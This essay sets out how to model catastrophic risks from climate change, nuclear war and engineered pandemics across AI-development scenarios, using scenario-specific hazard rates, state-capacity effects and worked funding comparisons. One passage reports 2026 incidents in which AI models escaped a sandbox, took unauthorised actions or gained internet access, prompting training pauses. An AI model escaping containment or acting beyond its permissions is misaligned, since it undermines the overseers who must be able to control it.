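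Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI ended all emissions on the day it arrived. If it arrived five years later, the world would emit another 217 billion tonnes and warm by an extra 0.1°C. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects warming of about 2.5°C by 2100 under governments' stated policies.

Past warming would remain in both cases unless AI also removed carbon dioxide from the air. *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), a German news agency report, quotes a carbon budget co-author as saying that new removal methods offset only 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions in a year. These methods would have to grow about 17,500-fold to offset a full year's emissions. The report also cites a UN calculation that greenhouse gas emissions would fall by at most 15% between 2025 and 2035 even if countries carried out all their plans. Two AI scenarios that diverge in 2028 will therefore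 have almost the same climate in 2035.

Spreading Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change evenly over the century puts as much risk in 2030 as in 2090, although the planet will probably be much warmer in 2090. Applying this yearly rate only until the AI transition also gives a race world with five years of exposure just a twentieth of the century's risk. But the carbon dioxide emitted during the race would still be in the air after the transition, and whether it did harm would depend on what people or AI did about it.

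### What an extreme outcome would take

Ord breaks climate risk into how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. He thinks the outlook for the first two has improved since he wrote his book. Many of the worst predictions assume the highest of four standard emissions pathways, but the world is now heading between the lowest two. The IPCC considers it 95% likely that doubling carbon dioxide would cause less than 5°C of warming.

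That leaves a 5% chance of a climate at least that sensitive. The IPCC's best estimate for a doubling is 3°C, so scaling the IEA's 2.5°C in proportion gives about 4.2°C. This is probably too high for 2100, because a very sensitive climate takes longer to reach its full warming. The IEA's scenario based only on current policies leads to almost 3°C before scaling.

Feedbacks could push warming higher. Land and oceans absorb part of the carbon dioxide people emit, but less as the planet warms. Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025) reports that this weakening accounts for 8% of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1960. In 2026, fossil emissions fell slightly but total emissions rose, partly because of peat fires and damaged forests in dry parts of southeast Asia.

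Ord reports no similar progress on the third step, from warming to damage. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore as much a judgement about how well civilisation would cope with extreme heat as about the heat itself, so the factor-of-three uncertainty he attaches to it seems too narrow.

The climate's sensitivity to carbon doesn't depend on AI. The independence assumption is therefore correct for this part of climate risk, and a modeller should use the same range of sensitivities in every scenario. But AI can change how much people emit and how well they cope with climate change.

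### AI's electricity use and emissions

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA expected data centres to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or about 3% of world demand. Its newest projection is 1,000 terawatt-hours, and AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections limit the figure.

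Emissions from data centres depend on where companies build them. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that by 2030 coal is expected to supply about half of the electricity for China's AI data centres, and gas about 60% in the United States. The IEA projects that data-centre emissions will rise 70% by 2030. An earlier IEA projection has them doubling to about 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, which would be 2% of emissions from electricity and equal to 0.8% of all the carbon dioxide people emit today.

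Emissions on this scale hardly affect the climate within the period the model covers. If data centres in a race world emitted ten times the 2035 figure every year for five years, they would add less than 0.01°C of warming.

AI also affects emissions through the rest of the economy. The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. But known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules, or about 3% of consumers' energy use, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. The two effects could roughly cancel out, and the IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than the boost to growth.

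The effect on warming is so small that one projection is good enough for all scenarios. A modeller who still wants separate figures for each could start from the three alternative cases in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, which are called Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds. They differ in their assumptions about hardware and software efficiency, AI uptake and bottlenecks in energy supply. Lift-Off would suit a race scenario, and Headwinds would suit a technical plateau.

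AI might have a larger effect by helping researchers to invent better batteries, solar cells or reactors. But a five-year race would leave little time to build them and replace existing power stations before the transition. These inventions would have longer to spread in a delay world with capable but limited AI. If emissions fell steadily to half their present level over 20 years, the world would warm by 0.29°C in that time, compared with 0.39°C if emissions stayed at today's level.

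### A stress that raises other rates

Ord's view that climate change matters more for how it worsens other risks suggests a better way to model it. Let W_t be the warming since the start of the model, in degrees. The hazard rate for war or pandemics in scenario s is then

h_s(t) = h_s × (1 + k × W_t),

where k is the proportional rise in the rate for each degree. The modeller can treat recovery in the same way, by letting the chance that a global catastrophe becomes permanent rise with W_t. A society already short of food and water would probably find it harder to rebuild after a war.

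The next table applies the formula to the expert baseline of 0.24% a year for nuclear catastrophe. It assumes constant emissions and an invented k of 0.5, so each degree of warming makes war 50% more likely.

| Years before the AI transition | Added warming | Risk without climate stress | Risk with climate stress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10°C | 1.19% | 1.22% | 0.03 points |
| 20 | 0.39°C | 4.7% | 5.1% | 0.4 points |
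| 75 | 1.5°C | 16.5% | 21.8% | 5.3 points |

As long as risks are small, the difference grows with the square of the exposure time, because a longer delay adds more years and hotter ones. A model can therefore leave climate stress out of a race world, and the stress matters little in a 20-year delay unless k is much larger than 0.5. It becomes important if advanced AI doesn't arrive this century. The bottom row is pessimistic about emissions, since some cuts are likely by then. The middle row counts a little of the stress twice, because experts who forecast nuclear risk to 2045 presumably already accounted for some warming.

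A delay forced by war would slow the build-up of carbon dioxide, but perhaps not by much. The conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and helped cut oil emissions by 1.9% in 2026, but total fossil emissions fell by only 0.4%. In Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026), the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects emissions to rebound when the oil tensions end, as they did after Covid and the global financial crisis.

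### State capacity as a common cause

A government with high state capacity can stop some attacks before they happen, notice an outbreak early and keep it from spreading. Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, a government that notices the outbreak 12 days sooner faces an eighth as many cases.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways AI could weaken state capacity. Social media algorithms that reward outrage can deepen polarisation, which makes it harder for legislatures to pass laws. Misinformation reduces trust, and people who distrust their government are less likely to accept quarantines or vaccines. An arms race over AI diverts money and attention from other dangers. Large technology companies can also resist regulation, as when Facebook restricted Australian news outlets in 2021 during a dispute over a proposed law. They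 argue that these pathways exist but do not estimate how large the effects are.

State capacity affects more than one kind of catastrophe, so weak capacity raises several hazard rates at once. In an invented example, strong and weak capacity are equally likely. With strong capacity, the yearly rate is 0.2% for nuclear war and 0.4% for an engineered pandemic. Weak capacity doubles both rates. At either level of capacity, neither catastrophe affects the chance of the other.

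| Risk over 20 years | Strong capacity | Weak capacity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 3.9% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| Pandemic | 7.7% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
| Both | 0.30% | 1.14% | 0.72% |

If nuclear war and a pandemic were independent overall, the chance of both would be 5.8% × 11.2%, or 0.65%. It is 0.72% because both are more likely when state capacity is weak. Across many such worlds, a pandemic would occur in 12.4% of those with a nuclear war and in 11.2% of all worlds, so someone comparing them might wrongly conclude that nuclear wars cause pandemics.

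If state capacity differs between AI scenarios, the nuclear and pandemic rates also become correlated across those scenarios. Suppose capacity is weak in 55% of race worlds and 20% of agreed slowdowns. The average nuclear rate is then 0.31% in the race and 0.24% in the slowdown, and the average pandemic rate is 0.62% in the race and 0.48% in the slowdown. Both rates are 29% higher in the race, although AI has no direct effect on either.

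For a funder, the main consequence is that work on state capacity reduces every risk. Moving from weak to strong capacity lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 21.3% to 11.3%, a reduction of 10 percentage points. A funder who classifies the project as biodefence and counts only the fall in pandemic risk, from 14.8% to 7.7%, would record a reduction of 7.1 points and miss nearly 30% of the benefit.

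### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey of its AI panel, which also produced the catastrophe forecasts discussed earlier, included several questions related to state capacity. One was about how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian in its annual ratings. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expects roughly the same number through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

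These figures suggest that rapid AI progress is bad for democracy, but they don't measure how bad, because the unconditional forecast is a central estimate and four or more authoritarian states is an outcome near the edge of the range. An expert who expects two authoritarian states can still give four some chance even if AI progress is slow. The experts who gave higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression, and that rapid progress widens the range of possible political outcomes, mostly by adding less democratic ones.

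The panel also forecast the losses from cybercrime that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Median expert's forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Forecast losses for 2031 are about 52% higher under rapid progress. The experts expected fake videos, personalised messages and automated targeting to increase fraud, and many of those with high forecasts thought AI would help attackers more than defenders. Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and at that pace they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, which is more than the median forecast for rapid progress. The experts therefore seem to expect growth to slow in either scenario. They also gave different figures for 2026 in the two scenarios, although the year was almost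 half over and the scenarios describe progress up to 2030.

Cybercrime losses are an indirect measure of state capacity because they depend not only on the police but also on how many people report fraud and how well banks protect their customers. A 52% rise in losses is not evidence that the rate of pandemics or nuclear war would rise by 52%.

Some forecasts suggest that governments can act. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though only after their release. Respondents also thought a smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was more likely than not by 2050, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules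 before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Covid is a discouraging precedent. Ord says many people in biosecurity expected excessive caution after the pandemic, followed by neglect, but spending on biodefence was weak from the start in the United Kingdom and weaker still in the United States.

### Whether authoritarian governments have weaker capacity

State capacity has to be forecast separately from democracy, because an authoritarian government can be strong or weak. It can impose a quarantine without a parliamentary majority and monitor laboratories with little regard for privacy. But it may also punish officials who report bad news, and the resulting delay could do more harm than the quarantine prevents. Democracies also have weaknesses in a long emergency. Ord says people united against Covid for a few months and then split along existing national and political lines. He had thought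 very highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but thinks neither lived up to that.

The effect probably also differs between catastrophes. For pandemics, surveillance could reduce the number of private attackers, but secrecy makes it easier for a state to run its own weapons programme. For nuclear war, a leader with few domestic constraints may start a crisis more easily, and participants in the Carnegie workshops thought threats to the Chinese regime were especially likely to cause escalation. Four of the eight large democracies in the panel's question have nuclear weapons: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and India. If two of the eight, chosen at random, became authoritarian, the chance that at least one had nuclear weapons would be 79%.

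Without better evidence, a multiplier of 1 for authoritarian government is a reasonable central value, with a range on either side. Suppose greater authoritarianism in two economies raised every hazard rate by half. A 25% chance of this would raise the average rate by an eighth, which is much less than the uncertainty in any of the baselines. Authoritarianism could matter more by lowering the conditional value. A repressive regime made permanent by AI surveillance would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, so preventing a pandemic under such a regime would preserve a less valuable future.

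### How AI could strengthen governments

AI could also raise state capacity. Disease surveillance is a promising case because it involves finding faint patterns in a lot of data. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water or material from an airport's air conditioning, and compares it with known organisms. Ord points out that it could reveal a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms, because the amount of an unfamiliar sequence would grow exponentially. He thinks that if China had used it on patients in 2019, the country would have recognised a relative of SARS and probably acted quickly. The method doesn't depend on AI, but AI could help to search the results.

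The closest evidence on how AI affects administration comes from infrastructure. The IEA describes AI systems that monitor grids and transformers to prevent failures, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite work on detecting intrusions into computer networks. But the energy companies that the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using AI. If governments face the same barrier, AI will help capable states more than weak ones. The AI boom is also adding to officials' work, because applications to build data centres are already straining planning and regulatory systems.

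This evidence shows what particular tools can do, but it is little help in predicting whether a whole government would handle a disaster better. It does suggest that time matters, because hospitals and ministries need years to adopt new systems. A delay world therefore has a better chance than a race world of benefiting from AI that already exists.

### Capacity factors for each path

The baseline forecasts already average over futures with strong and weak capacity, so a modeller who doubles the rate for weak capacity has to rescale the factors so that they average 1. The table uses the probabilities given earlier for the four paths. The probabilities of weak capacity are all judgement-based estimates.

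| Path | Chance that capacity is weak | Factor if weak capacity doubles rates | Factor if it quadruples rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 55% | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Agreed slowdown | 20% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Technical plateau | 45% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Delay forced by war | 75% | 1.18 | 1.33 |

The capacity factors stay close to 1, even when weak capacity quadruples the rates, because every path contains both strong and weak governments. The biological multipliers already include DNA screening and other safeguards, so the capacity factor should apply only to the chance that an outbreak grows. The nuclear multipliers already reflect cooperation between governments, so the factor should apply only to recovery after a war.

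Averaging over state capacity can still cause an error within a path. Suppose humans keep control after 85% of races with strong capacity but only 63% of those with weak capacity. If weak capacity doubles the hazard rate, using the averages for the race overstates the expected loss by 5%, because more of the catastrophes happen in futures where humans would have lost control anyway. If weak capacity also doubles the chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent, the two effects nearly cancel, and the estimate is within 1% of the correct value.

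## Running the model and deciding when a simpler one will do

With the scenarios and rates in hand, a modeller can do the rest in a small spreadsheet. Each scenario gets one row, with six inputs:

1. the probability of the scenario, p_s
2. the yearly rate of the catastrophe, h_s, which is a baseline times the scenario's multiplier
3. the number of years until the AI transition, T_s, which together with the rate gives the cumulative risk, R_s = 1 − (1 − h_s)^(T_s)
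4. the chance that the event becomes an existential catastrophe, x_s
5. the conditional value, V_s
6. the share of the cumulative risk that the intervention removes, f_s

The value of the intervention is the sum of the products:

Σ p_s × R_s × x_s × V_s × f_s.

The modeller should multiply along each row before adding up the rows, because averaging a column first brings back the covariance error.

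The fourth input is needed because most forecasts concern events far smaller than an existential catastrophe. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates it separately for each of its 16 scenarios and assumes that recovery is less likely when competition is intense and AI improves quickly. It puts the chance that humanity can't recover at 20% to 55% if people keep control of AI, and up to 80% if they lose it. These are guesses, and they apply to catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity. A funder who cares only about the immediate deaths can set x_s to 1 and let V_s stand for the lives at stake.

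Effectiveness also has to vary by scenario. A vaccine factory that takes eight years to build removes no risk in a five-year race. A campaign for DNA screening achieves little in a slowdown where governments require screening anyway. A modeller who uses one average f for all scenarios will count the factory as preventing epidemics that happen before it opens.

### An example with the epidemic forecasts

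The expert forecasts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* can serve as rates for a simple example. The median forecasts for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths were 0.3% as a baseline, 1.5% if AI matched top virologists and 0.4% with safeguards.

| Yearly rate in the race | Yearly rate in the delay | Risk over a 5-year race | Risk over a 20-year delay |
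|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 1.5% | 0.4%, with safeguards | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| 1.5% | 1.5%, without safeguards | 7.3% | 26% |

With the same hazard rate everywhere, the delay is almost four times as dangerous as the race, only because it lasts four times as long. If the delay brings safeguards, the two are about equally dangerous. Without safeguards, the delay is again almost four times as dangerous, but both risks are four to five times as high as in the top row.

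The modeller has to choose which forecast fits which scenario, because the experts were not asked about a race or a delay. They forecast only 2028, assuming AI had shown a particular ability by early 2026, and the table applies their answers to periods of 5 or 20 years. The 1.5% arguably also belongs in every scenario without safeguards, including the first years of a slowdown, since AI has already matched the virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably met another of the study's 13 conditions too, by giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

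A later survey suggests a smaller increase. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the laboratory trial with novices found that AI made them five times as successful. The forecasters expected the risk to be about twice as high. Doubling the 0.3% baseline gives 0.6% a year, or 3% over a five-year race.

None of these figures is an extinction risk. COVID-19 killed far more than 100,000 people and did not come close to ending civilisation.

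### Comparing two projects

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. The first promotes screening of DNA orders. It takes a year to start and then cuts the yearly rate of epidemics by 20%, except in an agreed slowdown, where the law requires screening anyway. The second builds vaccine factories, which open after eight years and then cut the rate by 30% in every scenario. The probabilities of the paths are invented but close to those used earlier, and the example leaves out the path in which war forces a delay. The conditional values are the chances given earlier that humans keep control.

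| | Race | Agreed slowdown | Technical plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Yearly rate | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Years | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Cumulative risk | 7.3% | 7.7% | 26% |
| Chance of becoming existential | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Conditional value | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Share removed by screening | 16% | 0% | 17% |
| Share removed by factories | 0% | 17% | 16% |

Screening is worth 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ of the value of a future that humans control, and the factories are worth 0.98 × 10⁻⁵. Screening is therefore the better choice by 29%.

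Using a single hazard rate for every scenario reverses the ranking. At 0.3%, the factories are worth 0.37 and screening 0.29. At 1.28%, the correct average of the three rates, the factories are worth 1.33 and screening 1.11. Either single rate overstates the danger of the slowdown, where only the factories help, relative to the race, where only screening helps.

The 0.1% chance of an epidemic becoming existential is an invented figure. It doesn't affect the choice between the two biological projects, because it multiplies the value of both equally, but it would matter a great deal in a comparison with nuclear or AI work. If the chance were ten times higher, both biological projects would be worth ten times as much, and no published forecast rules out a chance that high.

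### When one scenario turns into another

The example fixes the scenario at the start, but a race can become a slowdown and a slowdown can collapse. A nuclear war could delay AI by destroying chip factories and data centres. A warning event, such as an AI accident that kills hundreds of people, could persuade governments to agree on limits.

AI companies paused training several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic also paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Mills and Sabin (2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). This pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error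 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). That pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

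In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and will be extended if safety work falls short. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

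These pauses are very small changes of scenario. With epidemic risk at 1.5% a year, the extra exposure from a six-week pause across the whole industry would have added about 0.17 percentage points of risk, and an 11-day pause would have added 0.05 points. The actual effect was probably smaller, because a pause at one company postpones the AI transition only if its competitors don't reach it first. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

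The race may also be speeding up. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a five-year race ran at double speed throughout, it would end 30 months sooner, about 20 times the six-week delay. This is only an illustration, because METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, but a modeller who recorded the pauses and ignored the acceleration would get the direction of the change wrong.

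A pause can also affect the conditional value more than the exposure time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that lowers the chance of a takeover, preventing an epidemic preserves a more valuable future, even though the rate of epidemics stays the same.

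Four pauses in a few months do not show that races often turn into slowdowns, because each was a single company's decision and none involved an agreement between governments. Amodei proposes a law that would block training or deployment when a model reaches certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Such a law might lower the biological rate, but if only the United States adopted it, competition with China would continue and the nuclear rate for a race might still apply.

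### A yearly model with switching

To include such changes, the modeller lets the scenario change from year to year. Each year, the model applies the current scenario's catastrophe rate. The worlds without a catastrophe then stay in that scenario, switch to another or reach the AI transition. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Current scenario | Stay | Switch to the other | Reach the AI transition |
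|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Agreed slowdown | 85% | 10% | 5% |

Let E_race be the chance of a catastrophe before the AI transition for a world that starts in a race, and E_slow the same for one that starts in a slowdown. Then

E_race = h_race + (1 − h_race) × (0.75 × E_race + 0.05 × E_slow)

E_slow = h_slow + (1 − h_slow) × (0.85 × E_slow + 0.10 × E_race).

A spreadsheet can solve these two equations for their two unknowns. The next table uses epidemic rates of 1.5% in the race and 0.4% in the slowdown. For nuclear catastrophe it uses 0.36% and 0.19%, which are the experts' baseline times the central multipliers. Without switching, the yearly chance of reaching the AI transition is still 20% in a race and 5% in a slowdown, so the average waits are 5 and 20 years.

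| Starting scenario | Switching | Average years to the AI transition | Epidemic risk | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | 5 | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Race | Yes | 6.2 | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Agreed slowdown | No | 20 | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Agreed slowdown | Yes | 10.8 | 7.2% | 2.5% |

Switching between scenarios barely affects a world that starts in a race, because most races end in the AI transition before anyone agrees on a slowdown. In a world that starts in a slowdown, switching nearly halves the average wait for the transition. The nuclear risk there falls by a third, but the epidemic risk hardly changes. The shorter wait is offset by the higher epidemic risk during a race, which is almost four times as high per year as in a slowdown.

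The lower nuclear risk doesn't improve the outcome overall, because with these probabilities 62% of the slowdowns turn into races before AI arrives. If humans keep control after 73% of races and 94% of slowdowns, the conditional value for a world that starts in a slowdown drops from 0.94 to 0.81.

Constant switching probabilities are a simplification. McAleese describes a hardware overhang, in which computer hardware keeps getting cheaper while nobody builds superintelligence, so more organisations could afford to build it. This makes coordination harder and a later race worse, so the yearly chance that a slowdown collapses should rise with its length. McAleese also suggests that people suffering from severe climate change might be desperate enough to accept risky technologies, which would raise that chance further in a very long delay.

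Catastrophes can also cause switches. Suppose a nuclear war during a race lowers the yearly chance of reaching the AI transition from 20% to 5%, and the yearly epidemic rate after the war is 0.9%. The remaining epidemic risk is then 15%, compared with 7% for a race without a war, because the exposure lasts four times as long on average, even though the yearly rate is lower. If 1.8% of races include such a war, this adds about 0.15 percentage points to the overall epidemic risk, and avoiding that increase should count as a benefit of work that prevents nuclear war.

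A modeller who adds this link has to remove the delay forced by war from the list of starting scenarios, at least for wars that haven't begun yet. Otherwise the model would count those wars twice.

A yearly model can also help decide how long a delay should last. McAleese guesses that safety research lowers the risk from AI at a roughly constant rate. If its returns diminish instead, he adds, another year of research will eventually lower that risk by less than other dangers add. Suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, and each later year lowers it by 10% less than the year before. If other technologies add 0.08 points a year, which is his estimate spread over a century, delay stops being worthwhile after about 24 years. If a treaty also slows those technologies and cuts their risk to 0.02 points a year, the limit is about 37 years. If AI stalls while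 the other technologies speed up and their risk doubles, the limit is about 17 years.

### Checking the result

The average of the scenario rates should equal the forecast made without a scenario. The two-project example fails this test, because its rates average 1.28% and the experts forecast 0.3% for 2028. A modeller who trusts the 0.3% should multiply every rate by 0.3/1.28, which gives 0.35% for the race and plateau and 0.09% for the slowdown. Both projects then lose most of their value, but screening is still worth about a quarter more than the other.

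There is good reason to distrust the 0.3% here. The experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, so they gave too little weight to the more dangerous conditions. A modeller can therefore keep the higher average, but should explain why it differs from the forecast. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that an error in its own starting probability of 26% would change all of its estimates by the same factor and leave its main recommendation intact.

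For forecasts that cover several years, the check also needs a rate for the time after the AI transition. The nuclear forecasts run to 2045, while a race that starts now and lasts five years ends in 2031. The model must assign a rate to the remaining years, even if that rate is zero, for its total to be comparable with the experts' 5%.

The chance that an epidemic becomes existential needs a separate check. In the example, the overall risk of an epidemic is 11%, so the existential risk is 0.011%. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30 over the century. To reach that figure before the AI transition, about 30% of epidemics with over 100,000 deaths would have to be existential, which is not believable. His estimate covers more years and more advanced technology, but the gap also suggests that the existential risk comes mainly from a few much worse pathogens, which need their own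 baseline.

Modellers should show the result for each scenario as well as the total. The plateau has a probability of 0.2 but accounts for 61% of the value of screening and 74% of the value of the factories. A reader who thinks a plateau is less likely than that can then see that both totals are too high. Moving 0.1 of probability from the plateau to the race increases screening's lead over the factories from 29% to 57%.

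The modeller should also change several multipliers at the same time. The table starts from the example and varies two of its rates.

| Rates | Value of screening | Value of factories |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| Race lowered to 0.9% | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| Slowdown raised to 0.6% | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Both changes | 1.07 | 1.09 |

Screening is still the better option after either change alone, so a modeller who tested the rates one at a time would call the result robust. But with both changes, the factories are slightly better.

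Multipliers also tend to be wrong together. If AI helps attackers less than the experts thought, the rates in the race and the plateau are both too high. With the doubling that Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected, both would be 0.6%, and the factories would win by 0.59 to 0.56. If the safeguards fail, the slowdown's rate is too low. It therefore makes sense to vary a few underlying causes, such as AI's usefulness to attackers and the strength of safeguards, and let each one change every multiplier it affects. If a simulation draws each multiplier independently, many of the errors will cancel out and the range of results will be too narrow.

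### The objection from false precision

A sceptic can object that nobody knows how much more likely a pandemic is in a race, so a table with a separate multiplier for every scenario makes guesses look like measurements. The disagreement between forecasters supports this objection. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that reviewers of a well-known model of AI risk by Joseph Carlsmith gave answers that differed by about six orders of magnitude, although they all used the same framework to break the problem into parts. Extra inputs also give a modeller more ways to get the result they wanted.

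Using one rate for all scenarios is also a guess, with every multiplier set to 1. It assumes that neither a race nor a treaty changes the danger at all, and it usually comes without a range, though it looks more modest because it needs fewer numbers. Amodei rejects the similar idea that AI has "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that whether someone can use AI to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in presenting the risks as manageable, but the experts who expected safeguards to cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% agree with him on this point.

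People can also revise their conditional guesses in response to evidence. After Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the results of the laboratory trial and one another's forecasts, most lowered their risk estimates slightly and the range narrowed. Some of this change may be conformity, since people who see the group's answers tend to move towards them.

The sceptic is still partly right, because a bad guess can be worse than no adjustment. Suppose the true multipliers typically differ from 1 by a factor of 2, while the modeller's guesses are typically wrong by a factor of 3. Setting every multiplier to 1 then gives smaller errors than using the guesses as they are. But it is better still to move each guess part of the way towards 1. If both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the right fraction of the guess to keep is

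(log 2)² / [(log 2)² + (log 3)²] = 0.28.

A guess of 4 then becomes 4^0.28, or about 1.5. If the guesses were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.5, the exponent would be 0.74 and the multiplier about 2.8. The modeller has to guess these factors too, but the formula shows why weak evidence calls for a multiplier closer to 1, though rarely exactly 1.

Giving each multiplier a range is more useful than giving it extra decimal places. A modeller who writes down a low and a high multiplier for each scenario before calculating any results can't adjust them to suit a favourite project. If the ranking of two projects changes within those ranges, the model doesn't show which is better.

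### When one rate is enough

A single rate gives nearly the right total if T × V hardly varies between scenarios. If the rates vary by 50% around their average and T × V by 10%, the error is at most 5%, by the earlier limit on the covariance term. This might apply to someone who expects the AI transition in 10 to 12 years in every scenario and values the scenarios about equally. For valuing a particular project, f × T × V has to be nearly constant, and it often isn't when the project takes many years to start. If x differs between scenarios, the product should include it too.

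One rate is also enough if a single scenario dominates the result, which a high probability doesn't guarantee. Suppose a five-year race has a probability of 0.9 and a 75-year delay has a probability of 0.1. If the yearly rates and conditional values are equal and small, the delay accounts for 63% of the risk, because 0.1 × 75 is larger than 0.9 × 5. When one scenario dominates, the modeller should use that scenario's rate and not the average over all of them.

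Finally, the modeller can keep one rate if the decision survives the full range of multipliers. Suppose a project is worth K times as much as its rival at a single rate, and every multiplier lies between m_low and m_high. As long as the risks are small, the project remains worth at least

K × m_low / m_high

times as much. Across the scenario tables given earlier, the biological multipliers run from 1 to 10 and the nuclear ones from 0.5 to 5.5. A biological project that is more than 10 times as good as another biological project therefore stays ahead, and between two nuclear projects the required lead is 11. A nuclear project needs a lead of 20 over a biological one, but a biological project needs a lead of only 5.5 over a nuclear one. In the example, the vaccine factories led by a factor of 1.27 at a rate of 0.3%, which is far too little.

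This test deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the leading project helps only where the multiplier is lowest and its rival helps only where it is highest. Two biological projects that both work mainly in a race share the same multiplier, so a much smaller lead may be enough. The test also covers only errors in the hazard rates, so the modeller still has to vary the exposure times, the conditional values and the effectiveness of each project.

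McAleese recommends what he calls robustly positive actions, which are very likely to do good across a wide range of scenarios. His examples include safety research and keeping the peace between countries. Someone who only wants to know whether such work does any good probably doesn't need separate hazard rates for each scenario. But a funder with a limited budget has to choose between these actions, and their ranking can change with the rates even if all of them remain worthwhile.

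A modeller can start with one rate and calculate the lead of the best project. If the lead is large enough, the modeller can stop there. If not, the modeller can estimate separate rates for the scenarios that contribute most to the result. In the two-project example, a better estimate for the plateau would change both totals a lot but the ranking very little, because both projects help in that scenario. The choice between them depends mainly on the rates in the race and the slowdown.
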